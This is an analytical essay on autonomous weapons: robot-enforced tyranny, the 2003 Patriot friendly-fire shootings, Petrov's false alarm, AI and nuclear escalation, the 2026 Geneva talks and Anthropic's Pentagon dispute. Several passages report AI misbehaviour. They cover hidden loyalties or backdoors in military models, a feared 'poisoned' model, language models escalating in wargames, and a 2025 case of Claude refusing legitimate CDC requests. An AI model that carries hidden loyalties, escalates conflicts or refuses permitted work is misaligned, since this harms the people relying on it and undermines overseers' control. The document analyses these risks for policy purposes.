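Rulers also have old methods of making soldiers obey. They promote relatives and members of their own ethnic group, pay elite units well, and bring in troops from distant provinces who have no friends among the protesters. These methods often work. On the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* page, Chenoweth, whose research made the case for peaceful protest, now says "authoritarianism is winning", especially against pro-democracy movements. Autonomous weapons are most useful to a ruler where these methods fail, as they did in Leipzig and Moscow.

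The existing army is another obstacle. Generals who learn that machines will replace them have a reason to act against the ruler while they still command troops, and the ruler is in most danger while the robots are arriving but can't yet win a fight. A ruler could move slowly and describe each purchase as a defence against foreign enemies, which might be true. Forethought's examples of small coups suggest that the machines would not have to defeat the whole army if enough commanders waited to see what happened.

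Technicians could refuse to cooperate, as soldiers did in Moscow. Each would be responsible for 20 machines, so a strike by a tenth of them would leave 100,000 machines without maintenance. Sabotage might also be hard to tell from ordinary wear. But technicians are easy to watch because they work in depots, and they may be less likely than soldiers to refuse on grounds of conscience because they may never see what the machines do.

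Crowds might also treat robots differently from human soldiers. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that attacks on soldiers unite the security forces, which is one reason they expect violence to fail. Protesters could cover a robot's cameras or tip it over without giving the remaining police a dead colleague to avenge, and conscripts might quietly approve. Whether protesters could disable the machines faster than the machines shot them probably depends on whether the regime is prepared to kill people for vandalism.

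Finally, the force would depend on suppliers. If a fifth of the machines wore out each year, the regime would need chips, motors and batteries for 200,000 replacements annually. Few countries make all of these parts, so foreign governments could gradually weaken a robot army by cutting off its supply. But a stockpile might last for years, and components easily get around export controls, as the American computer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia did.

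Together, these objections make it unlikely that a small clique could use robots with narrow AI to rule a large country that had no other reason to obey, but they don't rule out robot-backed tyranny. An established government with money, factories and a partly loyal army is a much more plausible user of such robots. They would give it a force to fall back on if its soldiers refused orders.

### Keeping the machines out of one person's hands

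Forethought's main recommendation for armies is that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. An army could keep the ordinary chain of command, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of machines. Or it could require several officials to approve any order to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto it.

These rules suit narrow machines because they don't require the machine to understand anything. Suppose an army divided a million machines among 1,000 officers. A president who wanted to use 100,000 of them against parliament would have to persuade 100 officers, any of whom could refuse or call a journalist. That would restore some of the protection the marchers in Leipzig had, while needing only a small fraction of the people. The Pentagon's plan to put its separate drone efforts under one headquarters would concentrate control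 instead, though a headquarters with many officers is still very different from one person with the codes.

Davidson and colleagues also want armies to buy from several suppliers, so that one company's backdoor could not disable or capture all their weapons. They want the weapons to have a remote off-switch that works even if the AI does not behave as intended. More tentatively, they suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising. This proposal bears most directly on subjugation, because human soldiers can refuse to shoot.

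Their other proposals assume smarter machines. They want developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and to give outside auditors access to the training data so they can search for hidden loyalties. They also want the most capable systems shared among many people inside and outside government. A narrow weapon, such as a gun that enforces a curfew, can't judge whether an order is lawful, so the people who give and pass on the orders have to.

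The obvious weakness of rules against loyal robot armies is that a head of state who wants such an army is also well placed to abolish them. The report responds that some safeguards, such as terms in a supplier's contract, would be hard for one person to remove, and that many leaders seize power only when an easy opportunity appears. That seems right for opportunists, but it is less reassuring about a leader who has already captured the courts and the legislature, or who controls the factory that makes the robots.

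Even an off-switch for robot soldiers would not stop a president's coup if the president controlled it. Giving control to a court might prevent this, but an enemy who stole the codes could then disarm the country in the middle of a war. Generals would therefore have a good argument for building the robots without an off-switch.

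## Automated weapons, false alarms and nuclear war

An off-switch is only useful if someone notices the machine's mistake in time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, even though people were at the controls. A similar mistake involving nuclear forces could kill millions of people without a huge drone stockpile, a robot army or anyone who wanted a catastrophe.

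### Patriot missiles in 2003

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In that mode, it is an autonomous weapon under human supervision.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants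 Kevin Main and David Williams, whom the ministry named in a notice titled *Operations in Iraq*.

Most of what went wrong happened before that minute. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide rather than the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification system had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes to check a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the other air traffic. FlightGlobal reports that the battery's crew were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks.

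The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained the crew to fire early and trust the system.

Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that people would get a second look before any launch, but they left the computers in automatic mode. John Hawley, an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution failed. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer at battalion headquarters, wanting only to prepare, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the computers were in automatic mode, this had the same effect as an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile killed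 the pilot, whom CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White.

Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), attributes such "ghost tracks" to Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all thought they were dealing with an Iraqi missile. Their agreement probably added little evidence that the missile was real, because the radars were producing the error.

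The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootings and a third incident in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery. It counted nine engagements of Iraqi missiles, all successful or probably successful, during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots mistakenly hit friendly aircraft only about once per 20,500 sorties, but there were so few real targets that these mistakes made up two of the Patriots' eleven engagements.

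The board blamed poor identification equipment, air-defence systems that shared too little information, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than skies with many friendly aircraft. The identification equipment had also done badly in training exercises, and the board said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board recommended giving operators more control.

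Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are very bad at watching a machine that almost always works. The general who asked for help after the shootings described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules.

Human control can also make a weapon useless. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force required Patriot crews to get its permission before firing. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to do this, so the decision effectively took the batteries out of the war. Hawley says it was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles at them.

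### Stanislav Petrov and the USS Vincennes

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet officer received a false alarm from a satellite warning system called Oko, which reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. As Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None*, the Soviet Union was already on alert in case the Americans retaliated for the shooting down of a Korean airliner. Soviet forces had shot it down three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

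Oko soon reported four more missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would use far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not detected any. He later said he had not been sure. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for rocket exhaust.

Petrov showed good judgement, but he was also better placed to judge an alarm than the Patriot crews were. He had several minutes rather than one, and he had a second source of information. He knew that Oko was new and had faults, while the Patriot crews had learned to trust their system. Most importantly, he reported to other people and did not control a launcher. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, so it is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented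 a nuclear war.

It also matters what happens if the person does nothing. Soviet missiles would not have launched if Petrov had done nothing, whereas a Patriot in automatic mode fires unless its operator stops it.

People can also introduce errors that the machine did not make. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer gave correct altitude readings for the climbing aircraft, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking jet. Ding argues that the display was partly to blame, because it didn't directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work this out from successive readings during combat. An engineer had demanded such an indicator in the 1970s, without success.

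A person in the loop therefore does not add a fixed amount of safety. Petrov prevented an error, the Patriot crews failed to catch errors, and the crew of the Vincennes made an error of its own.

### What happened in RAND's wargame

In these cases, only one side's machine caused the trouble. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) explored what might happen when automated forces face each other. Players in a wargame commanded crewed and uncrewed forces in a crisis fought with conventional weapons. They could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and changed the settings partly to show their opponents how determined they were.

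Using a tougher-looking setting to send a message is dangerous because it also leaves less time to correct a mistake. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that players had not intended.

The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, probably because sinking a crewed ship kills people, which makes retaliation more likely. An attacker might shoot down a drone thinking it a low-risk way to send a warning, only for the other side to treat it as a serious attack.

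RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. For example, if a captain turned a warship away to show restraint, an opposing captain might understand, while target-recognition software would detect only a warship on a new course.

One game can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how likely it is. Other players might have chosen more cautious settings, and nobody in the game faced a real war if they made a mistake. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games. Researchers can learn more by repeating a crisis and changing one thing at a time. The Washington think tank CSIS, for example, ran randomised games in 2023 for its study *Algorithmic Stability*, varying what experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI.

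### Language models as advisers

More recent war games have used AI models as players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions. The models' choices also varied by model and by how the researchers set up the task. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices, so the models were poor substitutes for people with different temperaments.

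Those models are now badly out of date. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026) describes a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long and bitter border dispute. The paper concludes that nobody knows where AI escalation comes from and that researchers should find out.

Each possible cause of the escalation would need a different remedy. If the models escalate because the game rewards it, the result may have little bearing on a real headquarters. If the tendency comes from the models' training, it could appear in any crisis where officials ask them for advice.

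The Patriot's software compared a radar track with a list of criteria and misidentified the object. A language model giving such advice could identify the object correctly and still give terrible advice about what to do next. Its advice would be safer than an automatic launch because someone would have time to read it and argue. But the advice could also reach a president, with a persuasive explanation attached, and its effects could extend far beyond those of a Patriot's mistake, which are limited to whatever is in range.

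A model that gives such advice is hardly narrow AI, so the Patriot shootings are better evidence of what armed machines could do before general AI.

### Why nuclear weapons worry researchers more than swarms

Maas and colleagues doubt that drone swarms could kill a million people in the near term. They think military AI combined with nuclear weapons is considerably more likely to cause a global catastrophe. The simplest reason is that governments already have nuclear warheads and the means to deliver them, so nobody has to build millions of drones or work out how to deliver them.

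According to the figures Anthony Aguirre used, five nuclear warheads would kill as many people as two million drones. Maas and colleagues report that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet bloc and China. Smoke from burning cities could also damage harvests around the world. By one estimate, a war with 100 nuclear weapons would put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation, although some scientists dispute the climate models.

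AI can therefore contribute to a catastrophe without killing anyone, just by making a nuclear war more likely. The chapter describes six ways this could happen, and the table pairs each one with the main decision that people would still have to make.

| Route | How it could lead to war | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI in launch decisions | Software orders a launch, or picks the targets, after a false alarm | Whether to give software that power |
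| Pressure on leaders | Leaders rush because events move faster, or because they fear a rival's AI | Whether to wait |
| AI in supporting systems | A fault in a power grid or intelligence computer affects nuclear forces | Whether to treat the fault as an attack |
| False information | Fabricated reports make a crisis harder to understand | Whether to believe them |
| AI-assisted hacking | An intruder disrupts nuclear command systems, or seems to be trying to | How to respond, perhaps without knowing who did it |
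| Threats to hidden forces | Drones that track submarines make a first strike look possible | Whether to strike first |

Giving software control of a launch is the most frightening route to nuclear war, but few governments seem to want it. American officials say that a person will always be involved. The Soviet Union came closest to handing over control with Perimeter, a system that officials could switch on in a crisis. It would then launch the country's missiles semi-automatically, with a few human operators involved, if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin.

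The other routes are harder to rule out, because they don't require any government to decide to take a nuclear risk. A navy might buy underwater drones to protect its own ships, and a rival might fear they were meant to find its missile submarines. That fear could be enough to create a nuclear risk, even if the drones didn't work. An earlier RAND paper on AI and nuclear war made the same point about capabilities that an enemy only imagines.

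The chapter is persuasive about the harm, but it doesn't estimate how much AI adds to the risk of a nuclear war, which could happen without AI. Nobody knows the underlying risk either. The ranking still seems right, because a small increase in the chance of 100 million deaths matters more than a similar increase in the chance of 100,000 deaths.

### How a smaller war could draw in great powers

Nuclear powers rarely fight each other directly, so a crisis might well begin in someone else's war. Kempkey and colleagues, whose paper also covers terrorism, break this route into four parts:

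risk of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × share with great powers on opposing sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − de-escalation rate)

The paper puts no numbers in the formula, but a hypothetical example shows how it works. There were 61 active conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Suppose great powers backed opposing sides in a tenth of them, a tenth of those led to a dangerous confrontation each year, and leaders defused 99 percent of the confrontations. There would then be 0.0061 great-power wars a year, or one every 164 years. If leaders defused only 98 percent, there would be one every 82 years, so a one-point drop in their success rate would raise the risk as much as doubling the number of active conflicts.

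A companion formula deals with wars that poison relations between great powers without drawing them in directly:

risk of great-power war = instability effect × usual rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars

An instability effect of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference, and a higher value means that they make things worse. They might do so, for example, by spreading disinformation or by revealing new weapons that rivals then feel they have to match.

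The strongest objection is that superpowers backed the combatants in dozens of Cold War conflicts, and none led to war between the United States and the Soviet Union. If there were 50 such conflicts, a standard statistical rule suggests that the chance of escalation in each was at most about 6 percent. A 6 percent risk would still be very dangerous to take repeatedly. Governments also back local forces partly to avoid fighting each other, and they can back down more easily when they can deny involvement.

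Kempkey and colleagues reply that past crises did not lead to nuclear war because leaders managed them successfully, not because the risk was low. Leaders had direct lines of communication, hours to make decisions and a shared understanding of what might provoke a nuclear response. Autonomous weapons could take away that time if they misidentified a great power's ship or aircraft and attacked it. Kempkey and colleagues think AI is likely to make both great-power involvement and escalation more common, but accept that the overall effect could be small.

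### Could automation make false alarms less dangerous?

Better software might have prevented every mistake described above. It could have given the first Patriot crew a full picture of the air traffic, shown the Vincennes crew that the airliner was climbing, and recognised sunlight on clouds. Kempkey and colleagues accept that AI could improve early warning and crisis management, perhaps enough to outweigh the damage it does to them.

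Early-warning systems have plenty of room for improvement. Between 1977 and 1984, American systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week. If the staff who assessed them had been right 99.9 percent of the time, they would have passed on about one false alarm as real over those eight years. Other people would then have checked it, but no one would want to rely on that check. Software that removed nine out of ten false alarms would cut the expected number passed on as real to about 0.1.

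That benefit depends on the staff remaining just as careful. With only 115 false alarms in eight years, they would get less practice at recognizing them, and automation bias would make each alarm more convincing. Petrov was suspicious partly because he knew that his system was unreliable. If the staff's accuracy fell from 99.9 to 99 percent, they would again pass on about one false alarm, cancelling the benefit of the better software.

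Automation could also give leaders more time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. If software cut the time needed to check a warning from ten minutes to one, a president would have nine more minutes to telephone Moscow. The armed forces might instead use that time to prepare a faster response. Maas and colleagues worry more about the second possibility, since militaries often buy AI for its speed.

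Developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train software on. Many of the experts RAND consulted feared that an enemy could hack even a very capable system, corrupt its training data or feed it misleading inputs.

The case for automation is strongest when software sorts warnings and shows people its evidence, and weakest when the same software controls a weapon, because nobody can then use the time it saves to check the warning. Hawley makes an exception for defence against a large missile attack, where people would be too slow. A defence system that mistakes an aircraft for an incoming missile can kill the crew, but launching a nuclear weapon by mistake can start the war that the warning system is meant to prevent.

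### How few people it would take

An accident can begin with far fewer people than a deliberate massacre requires. One officer's ambiguous order led to the destruction of the F/A-18. Kempkey and colleagues cite a Cold War case in which a rushed alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base left a single crew physically able to launch nuclear missiles without authorisation. Maas and colleagues also describe "catalytic" escalation, in which an outsider provokes a war between two nuclear powers. A small group of hackers could attempt this without owning any weapons, but they would have to deceive at least one government that has strong reasons to check.

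A small incident would still have to escalate through many steps to cause a nuclear war. For example, an uncrewed Chinese patrol boat might misread a manoeuvre in the South China Sea and fire on a Philippine ship. The Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States, so it could ask for help, and the United States could send warships. If automated defences on both sides then opened fire, several ships might sink before anyone in Beijing or Washington understood what was happening.

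Software could trigger the first shot and speed up the fighting at sea, but people would have decided to send the boat, choose its settings, invoke the treaty and dispatch the warships. As far as anyone knows, people would also have to decide to use nuclear weapons, and they could stop escalating at any point before that.

Military incidents have usually not escalated into larger wars. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner with an American congressman on board, and the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, but neither led to war. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed about a dozen of Russia's long-range bombers without provoking a nuclear attack. These cases suggest that a single incident is unlikely to start a nuclear war unless leaders already expect a war, as some Soviet officials did in 1983.

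Countries make some of the most important decisions long before a crisis, including what safety rules their drones follow. Experts in a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution considered how uncrewed craft could avoid colliding with Chinese ones. According to Breaking Defense, they concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for their own drones even if China refused to do the same, or agreed and then cheated. Making its own drones less likely to start a fight by accident leaves a country somewhat safer whatever its rival does.

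## Attempts to set limits: the Geneva talks and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Most limits on autonomous weapons depend on the consent of people who want the weapons, unlike safety rules that a country adopts for its own drones. Two attempts to get that consent led to decisions in 2026. In Geneva, 128 countries considered opening treaty negotiations but agreed only to two more years of drafting. In the United States, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon excluded it from military contracts.

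### The Geneva conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties hold a review conference every five years, and the latest ended early on 21 November 2026. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

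Supporters of a treaty might have won under majority voting. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 66 parties ready to negotiate from an existing draft, just over half of all parties. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then formally proposed starting negotiations. During the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site JURIST.

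*UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the conference, kept out observers including the European Union, and blocked formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The article also cites two EU diplomats as saying that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" without insisting that it be binding.

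The parties eventually told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument and report back in 2028, and will decide only then whether it should be binding. The group had been told in 2023 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and adopted its final report on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. So the experts have moved from listing what an agreement might contain to writing one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it a watered-down mandate. The campaigners seem closer to the truth, because Russia can block the result in 2028 as easily as it blocked negotiations in 2026.

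In their working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts did at least accept a definition provisionally, and it is close to the ones that the Red Cross and the Pentagon use.

### What the Red Cross wants to ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross supports what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which it sets out in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Countries would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects are too unpredictable. They would restrict the rest by type of target and by the location, duration, situation and scale of their use.

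The table applies this proposal to some familiar weapons and systems.

| Weapon or system | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry gun that fires at human shapes | Ban | It targets people |
| Drones that attack any soldier or truck they find | Ban | They target people |
| Harpy, which hunts radar transmitters | Restrict | It targets equipment |
| Patriot battery in automatic mode | Restrict | It targets aircraft and missiles |
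| Piloted FPV drone | Not covered | A person chooses each target |
| Lavender | Not covered | It rates people but does not attack them |

The restrictions on area and duration would mainly reduce accidents. For example, a Patriot battery that could use automatic mode only during a missile attack would have fewer chances to shoot down a friendly jet. Restrictions on scale matter more for preventing mass killing. A cap on the number of autonomous drones that one commander could launch would address the central fear about swarms, though it isn't clear that the drafters intend anything so specific.

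Like Ukraine's reported rule, the ban on targeting people would still allow software to attack vehicles with soldiers inside. But such software would be much less useful for killing civilians in their homes, which is a good reason to accept the compromise.

### What the Pentagon's own rules allow

The United States has a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 text requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". They can exercise that judgment by deciding to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets. The directive therefore permits fully autonomous weapons, including ones that target people.

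Its main safeguard is review by senior officials, who must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Developers must test the software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. They must also design the weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and to stop or ask for further instructions if it can't.

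Some weapons don't need the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, which is when officials are most likely to want a weapon that isn't ready.

The directive is best suited to preventing accidents. It would have been relevant to the Patriot shootings, where poor testing and training were major causes. But it does little to stop intentional misuse by those at the top, because the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress. It also doesn't apply to police forces or to other countries.

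### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic wanted stricter limits than the directive. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon did not treat those terms as a security risk at first, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

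That autumn the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

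Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them and could not exercise the judgement of trained troops. Amodei said that Anthropic had offered to help make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

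Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance would apply even if the AI were reliable. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but Amodei argued that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. A promise to obey the law would not prevent that, because the purchases are currently legal.

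The Pentagon said publicly that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing people from targeting decisions, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). It disagreed with Anthropic mostly about who should decide. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make exceptions. He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief on the government's side, argued that a company should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations".

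Even people who fear robot armies have reason to take that argument seriously. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and Forethought's report on coups lists the leaders of AI companies among those most likely to seize power. A company that could switch off a country's weapons would be dangerous, but Anthropic could not do that. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, enforce its terms technically, or shut down a model it had delivered.

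### Two courts, two rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In the California case, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She noted that government lawyers had dropped the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

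The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other law. In April it declined to suspend the designation, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) published. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

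Katsas's concern differs slightly from the one Lin rejected. Even if a company has no way to reach a deployed model, it may have trained the model to refuse certain requests, and the model could then refuse at a bad moment. This had already happened in a harmless setting in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Limits built in by training are harder for a customer to ignore than contract terms, which also makes them harder for an army to accept.

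Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remains in force under the law that the Washington court considered. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that that court's ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

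### Whom the rules would miss

A rule requiring human control would not have covered the piloted attacks in Kherson, and the Geneva talks would do little to stop a seizure of power either. The convention covers wars, including civil wars for countries that have accepted a 2001 amendment, but it excludes riots and similar disturbances inside a country. A president who sent autonomous guns to enforce a curfew might not violate it. The parties could give a new protocol a wider scope, and the experts' draft still has its reference to the convention's scope in square brackets, which usually means the wording is unsettled. But even a wider protocol would rely on national courts and officials to enforce it, and a ruler planning a coup would try to control them first.

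Anthropic's condition on surveillance addresses this danger more directly than anything discussed in Geneva. To hold down a population, a regime has to know who its opponents are and where they live. Robots are still bad at the police work needed to find this out, but software that reads everyone's records could do much of it. The condition is a weak safeguard, though, because Anthropic could not have detected a violation.

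Cartels and terrorists would ignore all these rules. The Red Cross expects autonomous weapons to spread to armed groups and criminal organisations. A treaty could affect such groups only indirectly, by changing what they can buy, steal or copy.

### If one supplier refuses

Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, according to an article described in Lin's order. They had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to staff as "safety theater". Amodei was criticising a competitor, so his comment is not good evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

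A buyer needs only one willing seller. If five companies could supply a suitable model and each independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse would be about 33 percent (0.8⁵). With ten companies, it would be about 11 percent. The decisions aren't actually independent, and the government's treatment of Anthropic probably makes other companies less likely to refuse. Pressure from staff could make them more likely to refuse. A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

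One supplier's refusal can still cause delay. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. But Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so Anthropic was trying to keep its products out of certain uses rather than to stop the Pentagon from pursuing them.

The larger problem is that the attack drones now in use don't need a model like Claude. Even if every leading AI company refused to work on weapons, a government could still build the drones that hit Zaporizhzhia. It would have more trouble with tasks that need a very capable model, such as planning a campaign or watching an entire population.

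### Checking software and tracking parts

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but a drone with a human pilot and one that picks its own targets may differ only in their software. That software is hard to examine, even for an owner with full access. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its responses with a baseline. The Pentagon's lawyers nonetheless argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" version without being detected. A foreign inspector would have far less time and access than the Pentagon.

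Narrow software is easier to examine, since investigators can sometimes read the list of objects it attacks, as the Ukrainians reportedly did. But its owner can replace it. To detect this, countries could register a digital fingerprint of each weapon's approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single line. Inspectors could then check drones chosen at random from a warehouse. That would catch careless cheating, but a government could load different software the day after the inspectors left.

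A treaty could instead require armies to keep tamper-proof records of who approved each attack. After a suspicious strike, a government would have to produce the record or face the presumption that nobody had approved it. This looks more promising because it doesn't depend on finding the drone intact. But governments would have to show outsiders sensitive records during a war, and Russia did not even answer the UN commission's written requests.

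Controlling parts avoids the software problem, but resellers can easily evade export controls because the motors, cameras and small computers in attack drones are also used in toys, farm equipment and factory robots.

Controls might still detect very large orders. Two million four-rotor drones need eight million motors, and a private group that ordered that many would attract attention. The same order from a country like Ukraine would not, since making ten million such drones a year takes 40 million motors. Tracking parts could therefore help keep a terrorist group from building a huge arsenal, but it could not stop a state.

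### What a treaty could still do

The best argument for a treaty is that a small group might steal or take command of a state's autonomous weapons. When Libya's government fell in 2011, fighters and smugglers carried weapons from its arsenals into neighbouring countries. If governments never built large numbers of autonomous drones for killing people, small groups would have fewer drones to seize and fewer designs to copy.

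This argument is weaker than it was before the war in Ukraine. The rules proposed in Geneva would let armies keep their millions of piloted drones, and someone who seized those drones could add targeting software. A treaty would still make that harder, because the thief would have to find or write the software and get it working on the seized drones.

A ban could also help by attaching stigma to the weapons. It would give engineers a reason to turn down work, banks a reason to refuse loans, and officers a clear legal ground for disobeying an order. These effects would be strongest in countries where people can refuse without going to prison.

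The best example among the earlier bans the Red Cross cites is the one on blinding lasers. Countries prohibited them in 1995, under the same convention and consensus rule, before their use became widespread. In August the UN and the Red Cross urged governments to do the same with autonomous weapons before they "proliferated beyond control". But armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers. Autonomous drones resist jamming and save pilots, so armies at war will be much more reluctant to give them up.

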